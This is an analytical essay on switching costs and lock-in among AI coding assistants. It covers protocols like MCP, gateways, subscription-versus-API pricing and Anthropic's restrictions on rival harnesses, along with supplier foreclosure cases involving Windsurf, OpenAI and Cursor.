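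Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. In December 2025 it handed the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the Agentic AI Foundation with Anthropic, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md. Member companies fund the foundation and help run it, while each project's maintainers make the technical decisions. Anthropic introduced the SKILL.md format in October 2025 and opened it to other companies in December, but it was not one of the founding projects.

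Anyone can use these formats without permission, so Anthropic or OpenAI can't withdraw them from customers, but each provider still chooses which parts its own products support. He and colleagues argue that MCP lowers switching costs but leaves the provider with partial control over the choice of model, the login and the user experience, a dynamic they call "standard-as-moat". They also expect memory services to raise switching costs even as tokens get cheaper.

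Dodds (2026), in *How to avoid AI assistant lock-in*, finds that teams changing assistants lose saved workflows, written procedures, scheduled jobs and connector settings, but rarely miss the chat history. An MCP server may work with every assistant, but each product stores the server's address and keys in its own format. Dodds is promoting Kody, a product that keeps this material outside the assistant, so the account isn't neutral, though readers can easily check it by opening the settings files of two coding agents.

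Having to log in again is a fairly small problem. If 200 employees each use six connectors and need a minute to sign in to each one again, the company loses 20 hours. Model choice is a bigger restriction for people who use a finished product. Someone in the ChatGPT app gets OpenAI's models, however many MCP servers they connect. A developer who writes a harness on top of an API is the host, so they control the login and can choose any model. Memory may be the most serious of the three problems, because it grows with use and MCP has no standard way to move one assistant's memory of a person to another assistant.

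For the furniture shop, MCP would save part of the 24 hours it spent on formats. It would help more with comparing a second provider to the first, since both could use the same server. SKILL.md files are also easy to copy, but like any prompt, a file written for one model may not suit the next. Support is also uneven. Kody can deliver skills through MCP only as an experimental feature, which Dodds attributes to lagging support in the assistants.

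### Routers and gateways

A router or gateway sits between the customer and several model providers. The customer sends every request in one format, and the gateway translates it for the provider the customer has picked. Changing models can then take one line of code.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), an economics paper about suppliers that compete with their own customers, gives gateways as a reason to expect less lock-in over time. Besanson expects lock-in to last where a product depends on one model's features, on how much text the model can handle at once, or on fine-tuning. The furniture shop's figures are consistent with this. A gateway would save it at most the 28 hours spent on the address and formats, or 16 percent of the total. Keeping the conversations and search index on its own computers from the start would have saved 36 hours.

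Gateways have trouble with data that only one provider can read. OpenRouter's *OutputReasoningItem* has separate fields for encrypted reasoning and for the signature that verifies it. OpenRouter can pass these back to the provider that made them, but it can't convert Claude's encrypted reasoning into a form GPT can use. Even passing it back to the right provider is "currently unreliable" for people who use Cursor with their own API key, according to a reply on Cursor's forum in *How should reasoning content and encrypted reasoning content be passed*. A gateway that changes providers during a job also loses the cache, so the customer pays full price for the new model to process the conversation.

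A gateway also cannot keep a closed model available after its maker retires it. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that offers models from several makers, warns customers that it may change its notice periods to match Anthropic's or OpenAI's schedules.

The gateway is another supplier the customer might want to leave. Dodds raises this concern about Kody and answers that customers' work sits in ordinary code repositories, Kody's source code is public, and Kody connects through MCP. These are good protections, but Kody also runs customers' scheduled jobs, which a customer who left would have to run elsewhere.

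A company can avoid the extra supplier by writing its own translation code, as the furniture shop did, but it then has to keep that code up to date. For example, Google announced a format change to its Interactions API, which was still in beta, on May 6, 2026, and removed the old format on June 8, giving developers 33 days to switch.

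## Coding agents, subscriptions and restrictions on rival tools

The harness in Claude Code or Codex handles API formats for the programmer. These tools are hard to leave because of the material a team builds up around the harness, users' habits, and a subscription price mostly limited to that tool.

### What a team builds up

Suppose the fifty-developer company from the earlier example has used Claude Code for six months. One developer wrote the test command into the project's rule file to avoid repeating it to the agent. Another wrote a skill for preparing releases. The team added hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at fixed moments, for example to format code after every edit. It set permissions for what the agent may do alone, what it must ask about and what it may never do. A few developers created subagents, which are helpers with narrower instructions for jobs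 like code review.

Nearly all of this is text on the developers' own computers, and OpenAI has built a tool to collect it. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026), a menu item in Codex scans the machine for Claude Code's skills, hooks, subagents, instruction files, MCP servers and up to 30 days of session history. Codex converts what it can, then opens a chat where an assistant helps with the rest. An open-source program, claude2codex, does a similar job with one command.

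A file that a rival can read may still need work before it does the same thing in the rival's tool.

| What the team has | Where it is | What a move to another agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| Rule files and skills | Plain text in the project | Copying, and some rewording for the new model |
| Hooks and permissions | Settings files in Claude Code's own layout | Translating and testing |
| Memory and session history | Files on each developer's machine | Converting, without the encrypted reasoning |
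| Seats, spending limits and usage records | Anthropic's servers | Setting up again |
| Habits | The developers' heads | Relearning |
| The model's practice with its own harness | The model itself | Nothing can move it |

Permissions deserve the most care in the move, because losing a rule against touching the customer database could do much more harm than the day of ugly code caused by losing a style rule.

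Habits may matter less than one would expect. *Coding agents have no moat*, a post on tombedor.dev, describes a developer who kept hitting Claude Code's usage limits, moved most work to Codex and had to change very little. The main loss was the ability to start an agent from a phone. The post says switching takes no effort, which is about right for one person whose instructions are in ordinary scripts and documents. A company with fifty people, shared hooks and a security team would have more to do.

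The last row of the table is the hardest to measure. A company can train its model inside its own harness, using that harness's particular tools. A model that has learned to edit files by replacing a range of lines may make more mistakes in a harness that requires it to rewrite the whole file. But many developers have happily run Claude in other companies' harnesses, and some run other companies' models in Claude Code. For those developers, at least, the gain in price or convenience outweighs any mismatch.

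### The same month at two prices

Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists three paid plans for individuals, all of which include Claude Code. Pro costs $20 a month. Max costs $100 and allows five times as much use as Pro. Ultra costs $200 and allows ten times as much use per week. The alternative is an API key, which works in almost any harness and is billed by the token.

To compare the two, take the example session in *Manage costs effectively*, from Anthropic's Claude Code documentation. The harness sends 1,200 tokens of ordinary input and 50,000 that go into the cache, and the model rereads 940,000 tokens from the cache and writes 5,300. Suppose a developer runs 40 such sessions a day for 20 working days, using Claude Opus 5.5. claudefa.st's *Fable 5 usage credits* lists the model's API prices as $4 per million tokens of input, $20 per million of output and $0.20 per million read from the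 cache. Adding text to the cache costs $5 per million tokens if the usual 25 percent surcharge applies.

| Type of token | Millions in the month | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | 0.96 | $4.00 | $3.84 |
| Written to the cache | 40 | $5.00 | $200.00 |
| Read from the cache | 752 | $0.20 | $150.40 |
| Output | 4.24 | $20.00 | $84.80 |
| **Total** | **797.2** | | **$439.04** |

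That is about $22 a day. Anthropic puts the average for business users of Claude Code at around $13 per active day, with 90 percent of users below $30, so this developer's usage is high but not extreme. A subscription saves 77 percent if the month's work fits within Max's limits, or 54 percent if it requires Ultra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 for input and $40 for output, so the same tokens would cost about $728 through the API. Max and Ultra include Fable only up to a separate weekly limit, and Pro subscribers pay extra for it.

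The developer can't tell from the price list which plan is big enough, because Anthropic gives the limits as multiples of Pro, not in tokens. Users' estimates of the discount are higher than these. One commenter quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* wrote that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices. The makers of the code editor Zed, quoted in Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), repeated an estimate that plans had made agent use 15 to 30 times cheaper. The top of that range probably applies to people who used up their limits every week, while someone who would use only $50 worth of tokens loses money on Max.

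A $100 plan that includes $439 worth of tokens at API prices loses money only if those tokens cost Anthropic more than $100 to produce. The difference is often called a subsidy, but the API price includes any profit Anthropic makes on it.

Large companies mostly don't get this discount. On usage-based Enterprise plans, Anthropic charges a fee per seat and bills all use at standard API rates. The discount therefore mainly gives individuals, start-ups and small teams a reason to stay with Anthropic.

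### Why the discount ties Claude to Claude Code

Suppose the same developer prefers OpenCode, an open-source harness that works with many companies' models. Running Claude in OpenCode with an API key costs $439 a month, compared with $100 for Claude Code on the Max plan. To justify the difference, OpenCode would have to be worth $339 a month more to the developer than Claude Code. Its makers can't close that gap by cutting their price, because OpenCode is free.

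The discount does much less to stop a developer from leaving Anthropic altogether, because someone who moves from Claude Code to Codex gives up one discounted plan and buys another. It also doesn't penalize a developer for using both, since Anthropic charges the same rate on all three plans, $20 for each Pro-sized weekly allowance.

The discount discourages subscribers from keeping Claude while changing the harness. An OpenCode user can pick a new model from a menu and keep the same hooks, permissions and habits, while a Claude Code user who wants to try that model will usually have to try a new tool as well. By keeping subscribers in its own harness, Anthropic makes them a little less likely to compare models.

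### From a blocked login to separate billing

The conflict over heavy subscribers began before the one over outside harnesses. When Anthropic announced weekly limits in July 2025, it said that some of the most enthusiastic Claude Code users ran the tool around the clock and that one customer had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of Claude on a $200 plan.

OpenCode let people sign in with a Claude subscription by making its requests look like they came from Claude Code, until Anthropic blocked this in January 2026. Anthropic's abuse filters also banned some customers by mistake, and the company reversed those bans. According to PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non-official Claude API connections* (2026), Claude Code engineer Thariq Shihipar said that outside harnesses produced unusual traffic without the telemetry (automatic reports on how a program is running) that Anthropic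 uses to find faults.

The rules were confusing for some time afterward. In February, Anthropic changed the Claude Code documentation to prohibit using subscription logins "in any other product, tool, or service". After an outcry, it said nothing was changing (Engineer's Codex, *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*).

OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets people run agents continuously. On April 3, Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, announced that subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw and similar tools. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that people could still use Claude in them by paying per token. Some users got around the restriction by having OpenClaw call `claude -p`, a command that runs Claude Code from a script.

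On May 13 Anthropic announced a broader change that would have closed this route. From June 15, scripts and outside tools would draw on a separate monthly credit, spent on tokens at API prices, of $20 for Pro and up to $200 for the largest individual plan. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* notes that the credit came on top of the plan but would almost certainly cover less work than people had been getting from the flat rate. In the example above, $100 would cover about 182 sessions at Opus 5.5 prices, or nine per working day.

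The scheme never took effect. On June 15 Anthropic paused it and told customers that scripts and third-party apps would still count against their ordinary limits. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's coming share sale and a possible price cut by OpenAI contributed to the decision. This is a journalist's inference, but the timing makes it plausible.

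When a subscriber is signed in with a plan, `claude -p` and the Claude Agent SDK still draw on the plan's limits, according to an October 7 notice in Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). The SDK lets a programmer run Anthropic's harness inside another program. For other companies' tools, Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account* names API keys as the preferred way to connect. Anthropic may let paying subscribers use certain tools with their plan login, but it reserves the right to charge that use to "usage credits", which it bills at standard API prices on top of the subscription. It prohibits tools that misstate their identity. In the summer of 2026, Pi, an open-source coding agent, already displayed a warning to people who signed in with a Claude plan that Anthropic would bill them per token.

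So the price depends mainly on whose harness the developer uses. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* sets tighter rules for companies that make products for others. They may not offer a Claude login in their own applications or route customers' requests through a personal subscription, even if they build on Anthropic's SDK. They may, however, host an unmodified copy of Claude Code and let each user sign in to it. A company that makes a code editor can therefore offer its customers the subscription price only by including Claude Code.

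Anthropic has loosened its restrictions on rival tools a little since the summer. Max subscribers now get $100 a month in API credits, and Ultra subscribers get $200. According to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, the credits work with the Claude API but not with ordinary interactive use of Claude Code. It seems a Max subscriber who prefers OpenCode could spend the credit there through an API key and recover the plan's full price. The credit also encourages people to start building on Claude's API, which has its own forms of lock-in.

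In November Anthropic began testing Linked Billing, which lets people pay for an outside app's use of Claude from their own Claude account without giving the app a key. TMTPost's *Claude关联计费测试上线，第三方应用AI消费能“按需结算”* reports that users must set a monthly limit of no more than $50 for apps still in testing. Linked Billing solves the login problem for outside developers but doesn't give their customers the subscription discount.

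### Anthropic's reasons and its critics'

Anthropic has defended the restrictions mainly by citing limited capacity. "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", Cherny wrote in April, adding that the company was prioritizing customers of its own products and API. *Anthropic reverses third-party agent ban, introduces Agent SDK credit tier* reports that Cherny also argued that outside tools often bypassed the cache.

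If a badly written harness sent the example developer's 793 million input tokens without using the cache, the month would cost $3,257 at API prices instead of $439. A flat plan would bring in no extra money to cover this more than sevenfold increase for the same work. But this is a reason to count uncached tokens more heavily against a subscriber's limits, whichever harness sends them, because an outside harness that uses the cache well would cost Anthropic no more than Claude Code does.

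Shihipar's argument about support is harder to address by changing the price. When a request from an outside harness fails, the user often blames Claude, and Anthropic can't see what went wrong. A company could reasonably refuse to support such tools, but blocking them goes further, and Anthropic accepts the same harnesses when the customer pays by the token.

Critics think Anthropic's real aim is to push people into Claude Code. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the January block a "paranoid attempt to force devs into Claude Code", in a post quoted by *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, accused Anthropic of copying popular features from open-source tools into its own product and then locking those tools out. OpenAI had hired Steinberger by then, so he had a stake in the matter. *Invidious Musings*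 objects that a captive audience lets Anthropic neglect Claude Code's bugs, and that subscribers have no backup when Anthropic's servers go down because they can't use any others.

Not every developer was angry about the January block. One wrote that it was "the gentlest it could've been", since Anthropic could have closed accounts or charged API prices for past use.

The scheme that Anthropic dropped in June would have charged API prices for `claude -p`, which is Anthropic's own tool. A company that only wanted to steer people away from rival harnesses would have had no reason to do that, so the cost of round-the-clock agents must have been a large part of the motive. Capacity was also tight. In May, Anthropic doubled its rate limits and removed its peak-hour caps at the same conference where it announced a data center deal with SpaceX, according to daily.dev's *Why 157,000 developers are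 hedging against Anthropic with OpenCode*.

But cost doesn't fully explain the remaining restrictions. A subscriber can run Claude Code from a script within the plan, while someone doing lighter work in Pi may pay by the token from the first request. Whatever Anthropic intended, the rule makes an outside harness expensive for reasons unrelated to the computing power it uses.

### What OpenAI, Google and GitHub do

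Within days of the January block, OpenCode released a version that accepted ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscriptions through Codex. Its creator, Dax Raad, said the team was working with OpenAI on this. ChatGPT subscribers can therefore switch to at least one other harness, OpenCode, and keep the discount. In April, OpenAI introduced Codex access for business customers with no per-seat fee, so companies pay only for what they use. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts to usage-based pricing for Codex in ChatGPT Business plans* interprets this as a bet that people who try Codex will become hard for rivals to win over.

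Google acted more like Anthropic. In mid-February 2026, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, Google restricted without warning the accounts of subscribers who had connected its most expensive AI plan to OpenClaw. GitHub differs because Copilot offers models from several makers, so a subscription can tie a developer to Copilot but gives them no particular reason to stay with Claude or GPT. In April, GitHub still charged for Copilot by the seat.

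OpenAI's openness to outside harnesses is probably due in part to its market position. It was behind in coding, and OpenCode users who signed in with a ChatGPT plan were developers it might not otherwise have had. Anthropic already had the heaviest users and was struggling to find enough computing power for them. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) predicts that every provider will eventually have to move away from unlimited use because agents consume so much. If OpenAI takes the lead, its policy toward outside harnesses may well change.

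### Free months and bigger limits

On May 13, the day Anthropic announced its separate credits, OpenAI offered businesses two free months of Codex if they signed up within 30 days. The offer excluded developers already on one of OpenAI's business plans, and OpenAI promoted it alongside the import tool for Claude Code settings.

OpenAI was paying part of its new customers' switching costs. Anthropic puts the average cost of Claude Code for businesses at $150 to $250 per developer per month. If Codex costs about the same, two free months for the fifty developers in the earlier example are worth around $20,000, or two-thirds of the $30,000 worth of time the company would spend learning the new tool. The import tool also saves some hours of copying and translating files.

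Anthropic responded in less than an hour by raising Claude Code's weekly limits by 50 percent until July 13, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Locked in a Freebie War* (2026). For subscribers who used their full allowance, this amounted to a one-third cut in the price per token. The increase applied automatically to everyone on the eligible plans, including people who weren't considering leaving. Anthropic later extended the offer until August 31 (Anthropic, 2026). The extra use was available only in Claude Code, so the promotion also tied the subscription more closely to the harness.

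OpenAI's *The Codex enterprise promotion is now closed* says the company ended its offer after "a month of strong demand". It doesn't give the number of companies or developers that took up the offer, so it is unclear how many left Claude Code and how many only added a second tool.

Both companies had already made a narrower offer to maintainers of popular open-source projects, whose choices influence other programmers. On February 27 Anthropic gave them six free months of its $200 plan, and OpenAI followed with six months of its own $200 plan (*Codex for Open Source*, 2026). A maintainer who adopts an agent may add its rule files and skills to a project that thousands of others work on.

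Customers did well in these months, but a subscription guarantees very little about what it will include later. Around the same time, according to tombedor.dev, Anthropic ran an experiment in which 2 percent of new subscribers to its cheapest paid plan didn't get Claude Code. They paid the same price for less, which is the kind of change Varian warned about when discussing partial contracts.

### Claude Code without Claude

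Some developers keep Claude Code, with its familiar commands and all their settings, but connect it to a cheaper model from another company. They can do this because Claude Code lets users change the address it sends requests to, and the new address can belong to a gateway that passes the requests to the other model.

The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reports that some developers run Claude Code on other models, sometimes OpenAI's, to save money, and that Cherny got caught up in an online dispute over the practice in August 2026. Anthropic earns nothing from the tokens these developers use. If many customers did the same, Claude Code could keep its users but lose the revenue they bring. *KI-Coding-Tools* (2026), from the German technology site heise online, describes the resulting dilemma for Anthropic and OpenAI as whether developers should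 be able to use the companies' coding tools with any model or only with the companies' own.

Closing the harness to other models would protect token sales, but it would also give developers another reason to choose a harness that no model company owns, such as OpenCode, Pi, Cline or Aider. OpenCode has 157,000 GitHub stars, more than Claude Code, according to daily.dev, which attributes much of the growth to the backlash against the January block. Stars are bookmarks, so they don't measure how many people write code with the tool or pay for a model to run in it.

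Interest in lock-in has spread beyond annoyed subscribers. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees Kubernetes and other widely used open-source infrastructure, has published advice for maintainers. *Choosing a vendor-neutral AI coding harness* (2026) assumes that many developers will use an agent and treats the choice of harness as the remaining decision.

A neutral harness lets a team keep its hooks, permissions and habits when it changes models, but the tokens can cost more. After the January block, OpenCode's makers started their own $200 monthly plan, OpenCode Black, which reportedly reached Claude through a business API. They had to pay closer to API prices for usage that Anthropic sells to its own subscribers at a discount. OpenCode users can avoid this extra cost with a ChatGPT plan or a cheap open-weight model, so the restriction on Claude subscriptions gives them a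 reason to try Anthropic's competitors.

Another precaution takes less effort and works with any harness. The site tombedor.dev advises teams to organize their scripts and documents so that a human newcomer could use them without help. A new agent should then be able to use them too, and the work is still useful if the team never switches.

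## When the model supplier competes with its customers

OpenCode's makers buy Claude tokens from Anthropic, whose Claude Code competes with OpenCode for the same programmers. Cursor is in the same position on a much larger scale. Anthropic could hurt either company by raising its prices, slowing its service or refusing to sell. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier that competes with its customers weakens them by using its control over something they need.

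### What a supplier gains and loses

A hypothetical toolmaker has 1,000 users, all on one provider's model. The provider makes a monthly profit of $60 on each user's tokens and $100 on each user of its own coding agent. The provider quietly slows the toolmaker's requests, and 200 annoyed users leave.

The provider loses $60 a month from each of the 200 departing users, or $12,000 in total. If 150 of them move to its own agent at $100 each, it gains $15,000 and comes out $3,000 ahead. If only 100 do, it gains $10,000 and ends up $2,000 behind. Slowing the toolmaker pays only if more than 60 percent of the departing users choose the provider's agent.

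The toolmaker may also retaliate by changing its default model. If the remaining 800 users switch to another company's model, the provider loses a further $48,000 a month, far more than it could have hoped to gain.

The $100 profit estimate may also be too high. If the heavy user from the earlier example moved from an outside tool that pays API prices to Claude Code on the Max plan, Anthropic would take in $339 less a month for the same computing work. Anthropic would need a later benefit to make up for that, such as a user who is less likely to leave or an employer that eventually buys an Enterprise plan.

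Reputation also matters, because a start-up that sees a supplier slow down one toolmaker has good reason to support several models from its first day. The supplier then has less power over that start-up.

### Besanson's model of foreclosure

Besanson analyzes this trade-off with game theory in *The Inference Bottleneck*. In the game, one supplier sells access to its AI model and also has its own application. Several toolmakers need that access to offer competing applications, and each user picks one application.

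The supplier first sets an access fee and the quality of service that its own application and the toolmakers will each get. The toolmakers see these terms and decide whether to enter the market. Those that enter then choose how much work to put into their software and what to charge, and finally the users choose.

Quality of service includes response speed, limits on the number of requests, the amount of text the model accepts at once, and access to new features. A supplier can worsen all of these for a customer without changing its prices. Besanson treats an application's quality as a weighted average of the supplier's service and the toolmaker's own work, and puts the weight on the supplier's service at about 0.7 to 0.8 for coding. At a weight of 0.75, if the supplier's service drops by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the toolmaker would have to improve its own work by 0.6 to make up for it.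 In Besanson's model, the toolmaker instead invests less, because each improvement earns less when there are fewer users.

The main result is a formula for the gap between the service the supplier gives itself and the service it gives the toolmakers:

gap = [α × m × u × (1 − u + r) − f × n × η ÷ q] ÷ γ

Here α is the weight on the supplier's service, m is the supplier's margin on its own application, u is that application's market share, and r is the share of a typical rival. The access fee is f, n is the chance that a toolmaker enters, η is how strongly that chance responds to quality, q is the quality the toolmakers get, and γ determines how fast the cost of providing quality rises.

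The term before the minus sign is the profit from users who switch to the supplier's application, and the term between the minus sign and the closing bracket is the income lost when poor service keeps toolmakers away. The supplier discriminates when the profit is larger than the lost income. The gap therefore widens when the AI model matters more to the product and when the supplier earns more on its own application. It narrows when toolmakers leave more readily and when the access fee is higher, because each lost toolmaker then costs the supplier more.

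The formula assumes a flat fee, so the supplier loses nothing when a toolmaker shrinks but stays in business. Real suppliers charge by the token, as in the invented example, and start losing revenue when the first user leaves. On this point the formula overstates the temptation.

It also assumes a single supplier. Besanson justifies this by arguing that many customers have built their software around one company's model. The only term that accounts for other suppliers is η, which combines toolmakers that close, switch suppliers or move some of their traffic. Cursor already offers several companies' models, so its η should be high and the gap small. But η can't describe how a competing supplier responds, such as by offering the injured toolmaker extra capacity. Besanson leaves a version with several suppliers to future work.

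Besanson's formula is a reasonable guide to which conditions make foreclosure more tempting, but the paper's firm-by-firm scores don't follow from it. Besanson reports a gap of 0.27 for Google and says readers can reproduce such figures by putting the published values into the formula. With Google's values (α of 0.8, m of 0.4, 20 rivals and γ of 1), the part before the minus sign can't exceed about 0.084, whatever the market shares are.

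An extension of the model, called "open early, closed late", adds switching costs. The supplier treats everyone equally while toolmakers are deciding whether to build on its AI model. Once they have built on it, the supplier worsens their service until leaving would be only just worthwhile. This is the stay-or-leave condition from the section on switching costs, with worse service in place of a higher price. Some toolmakers expect this and never build on the AI model.

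As of April 2026, Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic favored Claude Code over other companies' tools, and rated the risk as one to monitor. Developers had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 got worse shortly before its successor came out, and Anthropic denied deliberately moving computing power away from it. Besanson points out that a capacity shortage would look much like foreclosure from outside.

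An audit could provide better evidence than complaints. Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a company's own product and its API at the same time of day for months, then comparing speed and errors. The comparison would be imperfect because a first-party tool adds its own instructions and caching, but a large, persistent gap would be hard to explain away.

### Windsurf, OpenAI and Cursor

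When a model supplier cuts off a customer, outsiders can see it without an audit. The restrictions on Claude subscriptions made outside harnesses expensive to use, but the harnesses could still use the API. Anthropic went further with Windsurf, a code editor that competed with Cursor. On June 3, 2025, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given the company less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all of its direct capacity for the Claude 3 models. Windsurf had to find capacity elsewhere and asked some users to bring their own API keys.

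At the time, news outlets were reporting that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told a TechCrunch conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for customers who would be around for a long time.

The OpenAI deal collapsed in July. Google hired Windsurf's leaders, the start-up Cognition bought the rest of the company, and Windsurf soon regained access to Claude. Capacity may have been tight throughout, but the change of buyer explains the timing better.

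Anthropic next cut off OpenAI itself, withdrawing its access to the Claude API, Wired reported on August 1, 2025. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken a ban on using Claude to build competing products by using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard in the industry and called the decision disappointing, since its own API was still open to Anthropic.

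This was hardly foreclosure in Besanson's sense, because OpenAI didn't depend on Claude to serve its customers. Anthropic also said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Later that month, the two companies published results from safety tests they had run on each other's models. A total ban could have made such tests harder.

A year later, on August 28, 2026, OpenAI itself gave notice that it would wind down its contract to supply Cursor with models. SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor two weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposes a shutoff date of November 12, 76 days after the notice and the longest the contract allowed. OpenAI also said it wouldn't supply Cursor with future models, including its forthcoming Astra.

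OpenAI's stated reason was that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. OpenAI added that it relies on custom contracts with large partners to make sure they comply and that the integration "provides for safety at scale". The Cursor contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

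Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor who is now an executive at SpaceX, answered that OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic and that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Many people online didn't believe the 5 percent figure, and Cursor had an obvious reason to play down the damage. According to a news report carried by Euronext, Truell was in talks with OpenAI to resolve the issue. The same report quoted Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown as saying, hours after OpenAI's announcement, that Anthropic planned to increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor.

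If Truell's figure was right, OpenAI was giving up little revenue and doing little harm to Cursor. Cursor also had other models to offer. It and SpaceX's AI arm had released Grok 4.5 in July and made it available on every Cursor plan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*).

Despite the cutoff, developers could keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own API keys, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this workaround doesn't cover several of Cursor's most convenient features, which need access routed through Cursor itself.

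OpenAI had good reason to worry about its terms, because Cursor and its new owner both train their own models and Musk had already conceded one violation. The safety argument is harder to judge. Separate API keys let OpenAI see which account sent each request, which should make misuse easier to trace, but they do much less to prevent copying, because GPT's answers would still appear inside software that SpaceX owns. The decision also suited OpenAI commercially. IDC says it strengthens Codex and turns access to models into a competitive weapon. OpenAI could have had all of these motives, and its announcement doesn't show which would have been enough on its own.

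Public accounts don't settle whether OpenAI cut the supply on November 12 as proposed or the talks led to some other arrangement.

A model with one supplier leaves out reactions like Anthropic's offer to Cursor. The offer is also hard to reconcile with how Anthropic treated Windsurf. Kaplan had thought it odd to sell Claude to a competitor, yet Anthropic was now promising more of it to an editor owned by SpaceX, which makes Grok. The obvious difference is that Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, which could end the rental deal at short notice.

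### Buying the tools that agents run on

AI companies can also buy the software that programmers and their agents rely on. In December 2025 Anthropic bought Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Anthropic distributes Claude Code as a Bun program, so a fault in Bun can break Claude Code for everyone who uses it. In March 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to buy Astral, which makes free tools that many Python programmers use, including uv, which installs code packages, and Ruff, which checks code. OpenAI said Astral's team would join Codex.

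Neither purchase gives the buyer the power that comes from owning a model, because Bun, uv and Ruff are open source and anyone can copy the code and develop it without the owner. If the owner made a hostile change to uv, someone would probably release such a copy within days. But the owner decides what its engineers work on. It can first fix the bugs that affect its own agent, or design features around that agent, and a competitor would have to pay its own engineers to keep up.

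SpaceX's purchase of Cursor gave it a different kind of power, because Cursor decides which models its users see first and has an automatic setting that picks the model for them. Besanson has a version of the theory in which a company that directs users' requests favors its own products more when users pay less attention and outsiders can't easily check. SpaceX could weaken Anthropic, one of Cursor's suppliers, by steering ordinary requests to Grok and leaving Claude for people who ask for it by name.

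### The cloud companies above Anthropic

Anthropic is itself a customer of its competitors Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the share of its revenue that comes through cloud companies has risen quickly.

| Period | Share of revenue through cloud companies |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 11% |
| 2024 | 32% |
| 2025 | 47% |
| First half of 2026 | 48% |

The figures up to 2025 come from 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which recounts Reuters' reporting on the draft prospectus, and the last figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic's sales through Amazon and Google came to about $2.16 billion in 2025. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million for this, or about 16 cents per dollar of sales. At the end of the year, they were also collecting 60 percent of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic.

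These fees complicate comparisons with OpenAI. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer spends a dollar through a cloud company, Anthropic books the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI books only its share of about 20 cents. US accounting rules allow both methods. Taking a 16 percent fee off 48 percent of Anthropic's $17 billion in third-quarter revenue would remove about $1.3 billion, still leaving Anthropic well ahead of OpenAI's $10 billion.

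The prospectus presents the cloud companies' sales networks as an advantage but also warns of conflicts of interest. 龙 reports that the cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could influence how much computing power they give it and how hard they promote Claude. Google could, for example, learn what a large customer pays for Claude and offer Gemini for slightly less.

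Amazon and Google would lose fees and rent if they seriously harmed Anthropic, though, and their shares in Anthropic would fall in value. Anthropic's filing projected that Amazon would hold 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% after the share sale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). In one quarter of 2026, Amazon booked more income from its investment in Anthropic than from its advertising business, according to Rijo. The shares give the two companies little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that generally carries no votes.

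The computing contracts may constrain Anthropic more than the shares do. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, much of which it must pay for even if its customers use little of it. At least $389.9 billion of that is committed to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX's AI business and Microsoft.

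Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion in signed business still to deliver, less than its second-quarter revenue. Kahn says it is now offering large customers cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend that they can't cancel. Customers who sign would face a contractual barrier to switching as well as the technical ones.

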